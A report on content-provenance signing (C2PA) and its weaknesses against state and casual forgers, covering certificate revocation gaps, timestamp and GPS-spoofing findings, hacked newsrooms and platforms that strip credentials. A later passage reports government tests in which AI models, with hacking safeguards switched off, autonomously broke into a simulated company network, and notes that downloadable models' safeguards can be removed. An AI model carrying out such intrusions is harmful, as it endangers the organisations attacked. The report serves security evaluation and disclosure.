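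The prankster would still not pay $10,000 for a signature worth at most $225 to them. But the $10,000 is mostly the cost of discovering the flaw, which only one person has to do. After that, others pay only to repeat the trick, which may cost little if they already own the camera. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Horshack planned to release the conversion software from his demonstration as open source because it has other uses in photography.

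Suppose repeating the exploit costs $100. If the public distrusts unsigned pictures, a signed fake earns the prankster $150 after costs, and an unsigned one earns $25. A prankster who values an evening's work at $50 had given up on unsigned fakes, but now has a reason to start again with signed ones. A flaw that is cheap to exploit therefore lets casual fakers through as well, and defenders who wanted to stop only casual fakers lose that benefit.

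Quick revocation can restore the advantage that states have over casual fakers. Casual fakers generally hear about a flaw from public reports, which also alert the manufacturer. Nikon acted within a day of the first report, so a prankster would have had little time to use the flaw, provided that the checking tools noticed the revocation. A state that finds its own flaw and keeps it secret does not face this time limit.

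All three broken systems belonged to conventional cameras, so there is no comparable case for estimating C for hardened devices. C is probably much higher for them, at least for a flaw or a stolen key. Young and colleagues expect nation states to defeat even the best implementations but don't estimate the cost. If each usable picture cost millions of dollars, the service might decide to post its bridge photo unsigned. Hardened devices would make no difference to the makers of the Cartier video.

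## How well are signing keys, certificate issuers and checking software protected?

A flaw in a camera lets a state sign false pictures in the camera maker's name. A picture signed in a news agency's name would convince more people, but the state would need the agency's private key or a certificate wrongly issued in the agency's name. Checking software matters just as much, because a stolen key stays useful until validators stop accepting it. Few pranksters would go to this much trouble, but well-equipped attackers have already done so in other signing systems.

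### C2PA's threat model

C2PA publishes a threat model that lists the attacks its designers have considered, what each would achieve and how to limit the harm. C2PA describes the document as unfinished and doesn't estimate how likely any attack is. A reviewer on threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack's blog, Shostack + Friends, liked much of the document but wanted more detail on how the designers had searched for attacks.

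C2PA assumes that attackers can study every published file, use signing software as ordinary customers and post to a large audience. It assumes they don't have anyone's private keys, although they may try to get them. It excludes attacks with quantum computers and attacks that get in through another product, such as a browser flaw that lets someone change what a validator displays. It also makes signers responsible for keeping their keys secret.

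The assumption about keys is a normal one, since no signature scheme works against someone who holds the key. But an intelligence service is the attacker most likely to get hold of one, so the more useful part of the document covers what happens if the assumption fails:

| What goes wrong | What the attacker can do | Who else the remedy may harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a signing key | Sign any file as the key's owner | Anyone who shares the key |
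| Someone misuses signing software | Put misleading statements under the software's signature | Anyone who shares the software's key |
| An issuer gives a key to a malicious party | Sign any file with a genuine certificate | Possibly all the issuer's customers |

In each case the false files pass validation until the issuer revokes the certificate and the news reaches people's validators.

Someone who steals a signing key can sign only as its owner, and misuse of signing software is often even less dangerous. C2PA's example of misuse involves a camera whose maker never records who took a picture. If an attacker slipped a name into the data the camera signs, viewers might think the maker had checked it. C2PA recommends that signing software reject unexpected kinds of statements.

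If a certificate cannot be revoked, C2PA may have to remove its issuer from the trust list, which would invalidate every manifest that depends on that issuer. One malicious customer could then cause many honest photographers to lose their credentials, much as Nikon's flaw did. C2PA also warns that frequent forgeries could exhaust the public's patience and lead people to abandon the technology.

### DigiNotar

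DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority for websites. In the summer of 2011 an intruder took control of all its certificate servers, including one that issued certificates for the Dutch government. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* reports that investigators from the security company Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and did not think the list was complete.

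One of the false certificates was for Google. Anyone who held it and could intercept a person's internet traffic could pose as Google and read that person's email. According to DShield's *DigiNotar audit*, about 300,000 internet addresses checked this certificate with DigiNotar, more than 99% of them in Iran. ITPro's *Iranians the target of DigiNotar hack?* includes a quote calling these figures the best evidence yet that Iran's government or an internet provider may have used the certificates. That suspicion is reasonable, but the figures don't prove it.

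DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, according to International Business Times' *DigiNotar Hackers Used 'Advanced Tools' for Intrusion, Report Says*. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities. DigiNotar revoked the false Google certificate only on 29 August, 41 days after noticing the intrusion. ENISA says the eavesdropping lasted almost two months, but the recorded checks of the Google certificate run only from 4 August until the revocation.

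The remedy was drastic. Browser makers and the Dutch government stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt that September.

### Storm-0558

The other precedent involves a much stronger company, Microsoft. In 2023 a group it calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read other people's email. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in 2024 that the group was affiliated with China and had got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The group took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

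The key signed tokens, short messages that tell an email service that a user has already logged in. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts and should already have retired it. It should not have worked for organisations' accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checking software let the thieves use it for those too.

The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. State Department staff discovered the intrusion in June 2023, when they noticed unusual activity in their email logs. They told Microsoft, which cancelled the key within two weeks. The board concluded that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

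### What the two cases imply for media signing

C2PA uses the same kind of certificate as DigiNotar issued, and it shares the weakness that the intruder exploited. Google's own security made no difference, because browsers trusted DigiNotar to vouch for any website. Similarly, someone who controlled an issuer on C2PA's trust list could make a new certificate in another product's name, or in a broadcaster's name if the list covers news organisations. This is a greater danger than a stolen key, which lets the thief sign only as its owner. The European broadcasters' claim that no adversary can impersonate a publisher therefore depends on every issuer that the reader's validator accepts.

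Fact-checkers could reduce this risk. C2PA notes that a validator built for a limited set of sources can accept only the issuers those sources use. Validators may also let people keep an "address book" of certificates they trust. A fact-checking desk that knew which certificate a broadcaster used could notice a false one from elsewhere. Ordinary viewers are unlikely to go to that trouble.

Young and colleagues found that signing in a well-run data centre supports more confident results than signing in an ordinary camera. The Storm-0558 case complicates this finding because a central signing service is a single target for a foreign intelligence service, and even Microsoft lost a key and could not explain how.

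In some ways a false media signature is more useful than what these attackers had. DigiNotar's intruder needed control over people's internet connections, while a propagandist only has to post a file. The remedies for websites and email also worked better than those for media. Once browsers rejected DigiNotar, its false certificates stopped working on people's next visit, and honest websites could buy new certificates. Microsoft ran both the signing and the checking, so it could cancel its key everywhere. A broadcaster that cancels a key has to rely on other companies' validators to detect the cancellation, and it can't replace the signatures on copies that people have already downloaded.

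Propaganda is harder to hide than spying because the public has to see it. Storm-0558 could read mail for weeks without being noticed, but a broadcaster would soon learn of a widely seen fake that impersonated it.

### An independent test of C2PA

Golaszewski and colleagues, whose finding about revoked certificates was discussed earlier, call their work the first comprehensive, independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Co-author Edward Zieglar works for the NSA, and co-author Neal Krawetz runs the FotoForensics site and has long criticised C2PA.

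They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of the conformance programme, through which C2PA certifies products. They also applied formal methods, which means that they described the protocol mathematically and used software to look for ways in which an attacker could make its participants disagree. C2PA makes two security claims, according to the researchers, and they added three goals that they think any provenance system needs:

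| Goal | What it requires | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect any tampering with the credential | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers | C2PA |
| Timestamp agreement | The signing device and the validator agree on the timestamp | The researchers |
| Validator consistency | Validators with the same version and trust lists reach the same verdict | The researchers |
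| Strong file integrity | Validators detect a change anywhere in the file | The researchers |

They conclude that C2PA meets none of the five, but they call the underlying cryptography "battle tested". C2PA fails its own two goals because validators may accept a certificate after its revocation. An attacker needs a compromised key to exploit this, so the fault greatly helps a state that has stolen one but doesn't help a prankster without one.

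#### Revoked certificates

The researchers tested Adam Horshack's AI-generated picture from the Nikon Z6 III, whose certificate Nikon had since revoked. Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid more than six months later. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, although both had passed C2PA's certification. (The researchers date the revocation to November 2025, but Nikon had announced it in September.)

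Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification requires a validator to use any revocation information stored in the file. If there is none, the validator queries the certificate's issuer only if the validator is online and "desires to verify" the certificate's status, so this check is optional. If the issuer provides no way to check, the validator must treat the certificate as good.

According to PetaPixel, C2PA's development kit can already check for revocation but doesn't do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed it. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on for everyone.

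C2PA left the revocation check optional to protect privacy. The check uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol, which asks the issuer about one certificate, so the issuer may learn that someone is looking at that signer's work. NCC Group's *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* mentions "verification beaconing" among the problems the Maryland researchers identified. Golaszewski and colleagues would rather let validators download a complete list of revoked certificates, which reveals nothing about the file being checked. C2PA forbids such lists because they can be large and slow to download. The researchers' argument seems stronger, at least for newsrooms, which could download a list once a day.

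A stored answer has a different weakness, because it gives the certificate's status at only one moment. If a thief signs a fake before anyone notices the theft, the issuer will truthfully report the certificate as good. Version 2.3 lets a validator rely on that stored answer without a fresh online check, so revoking the certificate later may have no effect on the fake.

These gaps change an earlier result from the model with invented numbers. If a false signature cost $1,000,000, revocation could make it unprofitable as long as it came before the state had won about 44% of the extra belief. That assumed that every validator noticed. Let f be the share of extra belief that the state has won by the time of revocation, and r the share of later checks that detect the revocation. The state then keeps this fraction of the signature's value:

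1 − r(1 − f)

If r is zero, the state keeps the signature's full value of $2,250,000, however fast the issuer revokes the certificate. Even if the issuer acts when f is only 0.1, the state loses money only if r is above roughly 0.62. Nikon revoked its certificates promptly by most standards, but a low r could still have left much of a forgery's value intact.

#### Timestamps and locations

The trusted timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. The researchers replaced an image's original timestamp with another, and validators displayed the altered date without warning. C2PA describes the same problem in its threat model, using the example of a video of someone making a statement before an important event. A later timestamp could make it look as if the person had spoken afterwards.

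This weakens the earlier point that a timestamp would expose an old bridge photo in a new war, but the attack has limits. An honest timestamping service records the current time, so the false date can only be later than the true one. Version 2.3 also tells validators to reject a timestamp from outside the certificate's period of validity. Someone could therefore make last month's photo look like today's only if its certificate had not expired. The camera's own record of the time is inside the signed data and might still reveal the false date. The researchers propose adding a signed statement that contains a trusted timestamp, which nobody could swap unnoticed.

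They also changed the GPS location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. A certified validator, Proofmode Verify, displayed the false location and gave no warning. The phone had put the location in an "exclusion range", a part of the file that the hash skips. Signers use these ranges so that people can remove sensitive details later without breaking the signature. That would help the resident who filmed the rusted cables, but it means a location may be worthless as evidence. In the Cartier case, a location stored this way would not have been reliable evidence that the supposed New York shop worker was in Russia. The researchers think an additional signature could let people remove details without letting anyone change them undetected.

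Genuine files can also fail validation. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, which is longer than the image remained valid.

#### Changes since the study

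Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification adopted some of their suggestions, which implies that C2PA or its members knew of the criticisms before the study came out in April 2026. One change in version 2.3 matches one of their complaints. A manifest can now state which version of the specification its signer used, which makes validators less likely to give conflicting results, but this is optional. C2PA also extended exclusion ranges to another hashing method in version 2.3, which does not help achieve strong file integrity. The researchers say that version 2.4, also released in April, addressed none of their concerns.

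C2PA's news page listed no reply to the study between its publication and the end of July 2026. The researchers recommend against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. This is compatible with the NSA's advice to prepare for Content Credentials, though much more cautious in tone. The researchers' evidence supports the caution, since most of it consists of files that give the wrong result in real tools.

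### Certification and the trust list

C2PA, a non-profit hosted by the Linux Foundation, controls both the official trust list and the conformance programme, which certifies products. Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok have joined its steering committee. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that the trust list began as an "internally maintained & unofficial list". The list has been part of the conformance programme since June 2025, and C2PA allows authorities on it to issue certificates only to products that have passed the programme.

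That rule should make it harder for a front company to get a certificate, since it would first need an approved product, but how much harder depends on the approval. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes certification to buyers as "an independent signal" that a product follows the standard and meets a minimum level of security. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue.

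C2PA's conformance programme involves little independent checking. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk about the programme, says that applicants declare their own compliance in the first phase. The organisers chose this because audits are complicated and they wanted to start quickly. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme certified products without technical review and set no security requirements for validators. As a result, certified validators contradicted each other, and the researchers want independent security audits. They looked at version 0.1, so C2PA may have tightened the process since.

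Self-declaration would probably keep out a prankster, who has no company and no product to submit. It is a weaker obstacle to an intelligence service that can set up a software firm and wait for its application to be processed. There is no public evidence that any state has tried this.

Removing an issuer is technically simple. Version 2.3 of the specification lets C2PA attach an end date to each entry on the trust list. Validators then reject signatures with a later timestamp or no timestamp, but still accept earlier ones. After a break-in like DigiNotar's, C2PA could set the date just before the first false certificate was issued, which would keep most genuine signatures made under that issuer's certificates valid. But C2PA would need a reliable record of the intrusion to choose the date, and DigiNotar's intruder had deleted parts of the logs.

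How C2PA would remove an issuer is less clear. Its page on the programme describes how issuers join but gives no procedure for removing one, including who would decide or how quickly. That procedure would also matter if a government ordered an issuer in its own country to produce a false certificate. C2PA might learn of the certificate late, as the Dutch authorities did with DigiNotar, or never.

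The interim list that C2PA's checking website relied on before the official one is also still in use. C2PA froze it on 1 January 2026, but its certificates keep working until they expire. Files signed with them before then will always count as valid under the old rules, and C2PA encourages tools to label those files accordingly. This avoids penalizing early adopters, but viewers have to tell apart two grades of "trusted".

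### When the credential and the watermark disagree

Combining credentials with watermarks and fingerprints, as C2PA recommends, also gives attackers new targets. C2PA's threat model includes an attacker who makes a false picture with the same watermark or fingerprint as a genuine one, so that a validator looks up the genuine picture's record and displays it beside the fake. Young and colleagues' standard for high confidence would prevent this, because it also requires an exact match with the stored hash. However, a genuine copy would also fail this standard if a platform had compressed it.

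The two signals can also contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced AI images whose watermarks identified them as synthetic, while their credentials listed only human editing. Both signals passed their separate checks. This required no forged signature, because the standard allowed the signer to omit the image's AI origin. The researchers knew of no working system that compared the two signals.

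The researchers then built a check that examines a file's credential and watermark together. From 500 AI images, they made 2,000 files covering four combinations of credential and watermark, and 1,500 more that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The check classified all 3,500 correctly. The test was favourable because the researchers had added the watermark themselves and knew what to look for. They also signed the files with a certificate they had made themselves, so a validator using C2PA's trust list would have marked those whose credential and watermark contradicted each other as valid but not trusted.

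Even so, the check looks easy to add and worth having. It could catch a prankster or a careless state contractor who passes off a picture from a commercial AI service as authentic. It wouldn't catch an operation that runs its own image generator without a watermark.

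## What happens when a newsroom is hacked or the government is the publisher?

An intelligence service could get its bridge photo published under a news agency's name without stealing the agency's signing key, by breaking into the agency's publishing system and posting the photo there. If that system signs whatever it publishes, the photo will have the agency's genuine signature, and a validator will report it as trusted. The European broadcasters' claim that no adversary can impersonate a publisher does not cover an intruder inside the publisher's systems.

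Hackers have planted false stories like this for years, though not in newsrooms that signed their output.

### The mobilisation story in Poland

On 31 May 2024, nine days before Poland voted in the European Parliament election, intruders sent out a false "urgent" report through the Polish Press Agency (PAP), the national news agency, saying that Prime Minister Donald Tusk was calling up 200,000 men from 1 July. According to Associated Press' *Poland says a fake news report on mobilizing 200,000 men*, PAP withdrew the report after eight minutes and said it was not the source. The intruders then sent it out again, and PAP withdrew it a second time.

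PAP says its staff neither wrote nor sent the reports. Tusk's chief of staff denied the story on X fifteen minutes after it first appeared, according to Notes from Poland (2024), a news site. The agency's deputy editor-in-chief said that staff had found how the report got in and closed the route. Polskie Radio's *Cyberattack on Poland's national Press Agency PAP* (2024) adds that the management confirmed a cyberattack that evening.

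The minister for digital affairs, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that everything pointed to Russia and that the aim was to spread disinformation before the election. Tusk also blamed Russia. Both spoke during the investigation and cited no technical evidence, so Russian responsibility is plausible, but their statements don't prove it.

If PAP's system had automatically signed its text reports, the false report would have gone out with the agency's signature both times, and newspapers that checked signatures would have had more reason to print it. The withdrawal notices would have had the same signature, so newspaper editors couldn't have used it to decide which message to believe. If PAP had required an editor to approve each signature on a separate system, newspapers would probably have received the false report unsigned and the withdrawal notices signed.

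### Ghostwriter's planted articles

In July 2020 Mandiant, a US security company, linked a series of hacks and forgeries in Lithuania, Latvia and Poland to a single campaign, which it named Ghostwriter. Foster, Riddell and colleagues (2020), in *'Ghostwriter' Influence Campaign*, describe how the operators hacked websites or forged emails to spread false news articles, quotations and letters, mostly hostile to NATO. Articles under the names of at least 14 invented journalists, analysts and local residents then cited the forgeries, and regularly appeared on websites that seem to accept contributions from the public. If such a site signed everything it published, the operators could have got signed articles without hacking anyone.

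Mandiant's *Ghostwriter Update* lists 34 operations between July 2016 and March 2021, 20 of which involved hacked websites. Only eight of the entries mention photos or video. Most of the others relied on false quotations, statements, letters or social media posts, and a system that signed only pictures and recordings would not have covered these.

In February 2021, one operation made several hacked sources seem to confirm each other. The operators used the Twitter account of an official in Poland's education ministry to claim that the Polish army supplied female officers as escorts for senior politicians. They put a false official response on the website of the speaker of the lower house of parliament. An article on the website of *Tygodnik Solidarność*, a real Polish weekly, then reported the "scandal" and cited both. Mandiant could not establish the exact timeline, so it is unclear how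 long the article stayed up. The weekly published a follow-up explaining that hackers had planted the article. On 26 February, Lithuania's foreign ministry called the episode an attack on relations between Lithuania and Poland.

Automatic signing could have made the scandal much more persuasive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives it a 1% chance of being true and multiplies the odds by 10 for each trusted signature from a known source. Signatures from three independent sources would multiply the odds by 1,000 and raise the reader's estimate to 91%. But one group controlled all three sources, which the reader could not have learned from the signatures. The second and third signatures therefore added almost no evidence, and the estimate should have stayed near 9%.

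Signatures would not have helped much to identify the intruder either, because a signature on the false article would have named the victim, *Tygodnik Solidarność*. Cardiff University (2023) reports that Ghostwriter had been active since at least 2016 but was not recognized as one campaign until 2020. In 2021 Mandiant concluded with high confidence that UNC1151, a hacking group it suspected of working for a state, carried out parts of the campaign, but it could not say who had hacked the websites. Dark Reading's *Belarus Linked to Big European Disinformation Campaign* reports that the German government and the Council of the EU named Russia as the sponsor in September 2021. Mandiant later linked the campaign to Belarus without ruling out Russia.

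Some of the targets were government websites. WTOP (2021), a US radio station, reports that in March 2021 two hacked Polish government websites briefly carried a false warning about nuclear waste from Lithuania. That August, a false story that migrants had murdered a Polish priest appeared on the website of the Lithuanian municipality of Prienai. The mayor said the site had been hacked. A small municipality is unlikely to have an editor on duty to approve signatures, so any signing would probably be automatic.

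### Qatar and Ukraine 24

A planted story in Qatar had far more serious consequences. Shortly after midnight on 24 May 2017, the website of the state-run Qatar News Agency published remarks that the country's ruler, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, had supposedly made at a military ceremony. The remarks were friendly to Iran and to Hamas, the Palestinian armed group. Within hours, Qatar's government said hackers had planted them, and the agency's website went offline. Broadcasters in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates kept reporting the remarks as genuine.

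On 5 June 2017, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic and transport links with Qatar, in a dispute that lasted until January 2021. The four governments had older grievances against Qatar, so the story may have been only a pretext. In July 2017 the *Washington Post*, citing US intelligence officials, reported that the Emirates had arranged the hack. The Emirates denied it.

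If signing had required approval on a separate system, Qatar could have pointed out that the remarks had no signature. But the agency would still have held the key, so anyone who doubted the denial could have replied that the agency deliberately left the remarks unsigned, or that the ruler had changed his mind. A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery when the publisher decides what to sign and the audience already distrusts the publisher. Governments that wanted a quarrel with Qatar would probably have ignored the missing signature.

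On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began, the news ticker of the broadcaster Ukraine 24 displayed a false message in which President Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Social media users shared a deepfake video of him making the same appeal. The channel said enemy hackers were responsible, though nobody has publicly proved who they were. Zelensky dismissed the appeal in a video of his own the same day, and Meta removed the deepfake from Facebook.

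A station's equipment lays the ticker over the picture, so if Ukraine 24 had signed its outgoing broadcast automatically, it would have signed the false message too. Human approval is hard to arrange for live text that changes every few seconds. Signing by Zelensky's office would have been more useful, because his reply could then have carried a signature that the deepfake lacked. But the fake was crude, and Zelensky was well known and replied quickly, so a signature would have added little.

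### Automatic signing or separate approval

The four cases suggest that signing protects a hacked newsroom only if the intruder cannot reach the signing step. A publisher can sign each item automatically as it goes out, or require a person to approve each signature on a system separate from the one used to publish.

| | Automatic signing | Separate human approval |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder controls the publishing system | The intruder can get a signature on anything | The intruder must also deceive the approver or break into a second system |
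| Urgent news | No delay | Waits until someone has looked at it |
| An item has no signature | It did not go through the publishing system | No editor approved it, or nobody has yet |
| A false item has a signature | The publisher can plausibly blame hackers | The publisher has to explain who approved it |

If a newsroom signs its reports automatically, an attacker who has broken in can get a false one signed with no extra effort. Requiring an editor's approval makes this harder, but how much harder depends on how carefully the editor checks. An editor who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day may not notice one false report.

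Careful approval takes a lot of staff time. An agency that published 1,000 items a day and spent a minute checking each would need nearly 17 hours of it a day. Checking only the 20 most serious items would take 20 minutes, but then 98% of genuine reports would be unsigned and readers would learn to ignore a missing signature.

A fixed public rule would avoid this problem. An agency could promise to sign every report on a short list of subjects, such as mobilisation, election results and the death of a leader. A missing signature on one of these reports would then be a strong warning. An agency sends its reports straight to client newsrooms, so nearly every copy could keep its credential. If the agency signed 99% of these reports and 99% of copies kept their credentials, a missing credential would, by the earlier formula, multiply the odds of a fake by about 50. An editor who began with even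 odds would conclude that an unsigned mobilisation report was 98% likely to be fake.

Ordinary readers would benefit much less, because they would see the report as a screenshot or a social media post, where a missing credential means little. Separate approval is therefore mainly a way to stop a false report from spreading between newsrooms. That would still be worthwhile, since editors who reprint an agency report lend it their own credibility.

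Withdrawing a signed false report is also awkward, because the issuer has to revoke the whole certificate. Unlike Nikon, PAP discovered its problem within minutes, so the issuer could have backdated the revocation to just before the false report, invalidating few genuine ones. Validators that ignore revocation would still have accepted the false report.

### Governments as publishers

An approval step doesn't help if the approver wants to publish the falsehood. On 22 January 2026, US authorities announced the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest inside a church in St Paul, Minnesota. Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security secretary, posted a photo of her looking calm as an officer led her away. About half an hour later, the White House's account on X posted an altered version in which she was sobbing. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026)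 traced both versions with image search tools and found no earlier copy of the altered one. Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) notes that the post did not disclose the change.

A senior White House official confirmed to NBC News that the image had been altered and called it a "meme", according to Tech Newsday's *White House confirms altered image of Minnesota protester shared as meme* (2026). The deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, wrote on X that "the memes will continue".

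Calling the picture a meme implies that the White House did not mean to deceive anyone. Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, quotes Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, who thinks people who spend a lot of time online would recognise it as a meme at once, but older relatives might not because it looks real. David Rand, an information scientist at Cornell University, says that calling it a meme appears to be an attempt to avoid criticism for posting manipulated media. Rand's view is more convincing, since the picture was realistic, had no label and showed a real person whom the government was prosecuting.

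If the White House had signed the picture, a validator would have correctly shown that the White House published this exact file. An honest manifest would also have listed the edit, but a government that wanted people to believe the picture could leave the edit out.

Other technical evidence was unreliable. Google's tool for detecting its own hidden watermark first indicated that someone had altered the picture with Google's AI, but a later test gave the opposite result, and Google could not explain the discrepancy. The original photo was much better evidence because anyone could compare it with the altered one. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *White House posted altered photo depicting activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying* (2026) printed the two side by side. Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026).

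The alteration was this easy to expose because the government had published the original itself. If it had posted only the altered picture, the public would have had her lawyer's word against the White House's until her video came out. A credential added to that video by the device that filmed it would then have been useful. Provenance signing can help a person contradict a government if they have a recording and can safely publish it.

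A government can sign its own falsehoods with very little effort or money, so signing is worthwhile to it whenever a signature makes people even slightly more likely to believe the picture. The main drawback is damage to the government's reputation, and Dorr's reply suggests that the White House was not very worried about that. Michael Spikes, a media literacy researcher at Northwestern University, told Huamani that such posts erode the trust people should be able to have in official information. If he is right, every official falsehood makes people a little less likely to believe the government's later signed pictures, including true ones.

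State broadcasters are in the same position. Russia's state news agencies, which spread an invented transcript of a call between Emmanuel Macron and Andy Burnham, could have signed their reports on it. The signatures would correctly show that the agencies published the reports, but not whether the call took place. C2PA could keep such outlets off its trust list only by judging who tells the truth, which it says it does not do. A rule excluding publishers of altered pictures would also exclude the White House.

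A state's signature still has some value. A reader who finds a story on an unfamiliar website may not know that it came from a government, and a credential would reveal this if it survived copying. It would also stop the government from later claiming that someone else had forged the file. The government could still claim that hackers had posted it, but this would be much less believable if signing required separate approval instead of happening automatically. A government that wanted to be able to disown a story would therefore sign automatically or not at all, and much of Russia's output already hides its source by appearing under invented names.

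### Does a break-in still need a state's resources?

Ghostwriter's methods were often simple. Mandiant believes the operators took over Polish politicians' social media accounts through their email accounts, and it recommends two-factor authentication as a defence. UNC1151 mostly stole passwords with emails and web pages that imitated familiar services. A capable criminal could do the same. The persistence looks more like a state's contribution, with 34 operations in under five years, in several languages, each with its own forged documents.

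Breaking into a well-defended newsroom has needed rarer skills, and AI may be making those skills much easier to obtain. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, published test results from its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no weak point planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed.

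Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the cost of a typical success:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the models beat it the first time it was used. Besides applying known techniques, they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulated networks before.

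Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes test conditions that favoured the models in important ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, though without any passwords. The network was also smaller than most companies', which left less to search. On the other hand, the models had no internet access, and the network had no real users to trick with a false email, so there were fewer ways in. AISI regards the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

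In the model, which uses invented numbers, a trusted signature is worth $225 to the prankster when the public distrusts unsigned pictures. If $168 really bought a signature from a newsroom that signed automatically, the prankster's fake would bring in $82 after costs. That would be enough to justify the evening's work, so states would no longer be the only ones with a reason to break in.

The prankster can't buy that result, though, because the $168 covers only use of the model after someone else had arranged access and removed the safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on hacking, and reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists. A real newsroom might also have people watching its network, and a prankster would risk prison for something that brought in a few dollars.

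This ability is more likely to spread through models that anyone can download, because their users can remove the safeguards. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that such models were catching up with the best closed ones on hacking tests. They had trailed by six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the newer gap at four months and says the open models cost far less to run. If that gap held, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by about March 2027. That date is a guess, because AISI warns that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

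A group of paid propagandists would be better placed than the prankster to use such a model, because it has more to gain and may work from a country that won't prosecute it. The group would still have to break into the network first, which the test did not measure properly. AISI plans to run the next version of the test from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

If break-ins became easier, newsrooms that sign automatically would suffer the most damage. Having someone approve each report separately would be safer, as long as that person works on equipment that an intruder in the main network can't reach and reads the report before signing it. The intruder could still publish a false story without a signature, as the hackers at PAP did, and the agency would again depend on its staff to notice and withdraw it quickly.

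## Do platforms and viewers act on missing credentials?

The Polish Press Agency sends its reports straight to client newsrooms, so an editor there could notice at once that an urgent report had no signature. Most people see news pictures on social media, where a missing credential helps expose a fake only if genuine pictures keep their credentials, the platform displays them, and viewers suspect pictures that lack them.

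### What platforms do with a signed file

In October 2025, reporters made a short video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and checked that the file contained a credential listing OpenAI as the issuer and identifying the video as made with generative AI. They then posted it to eight social platforms using the default settings. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), all eight removed the credential, so nobody could inspect the clip's origin. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, by adding the phrase "Altered or synthetic content" to the video's description, which people see only if they click through to it.

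The platforms knew about the standard. Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta sit on C2PA's steering committee, and TikTok and LinkedIn had said the year before that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. A Google spokesperson told the Post that adoption would take time.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger audit that autumn. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved, but the best two labelled only 67%.

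Many of the misses were ordinary integration faults. IPTC explains that Meta's AI tool records an image's AI origin in an older metadata field, which Instagram recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google record the same information in a C2PA manifest, and Pinterest recognised OpenAI's version but missed Google's. Companies could probably fix such faults quickly if they chose to. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, said in May that Meta should have put a "High Risk AI" label on a misleading post. It was also concerned by reports that Meta applied C2PA inconsistently even to the output of its own AI tools.

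*Digital Provenance*, a technology guide from the consultancy Rubinlake, reports a newer test. In June 2026 a site called AI Identifiers tried signed files on nine major platforms, and only three took them in automatically. On the others, the files ran into transfer limits, moderation steps or old publishing software that strips metadata. The guide doesn't name the platforms or say whether anyone viewing the files on those three saw a credential. Taking in a signed file is only the first step towards showing its history, so the result is weak evidence of progress since the *Post*'s test.

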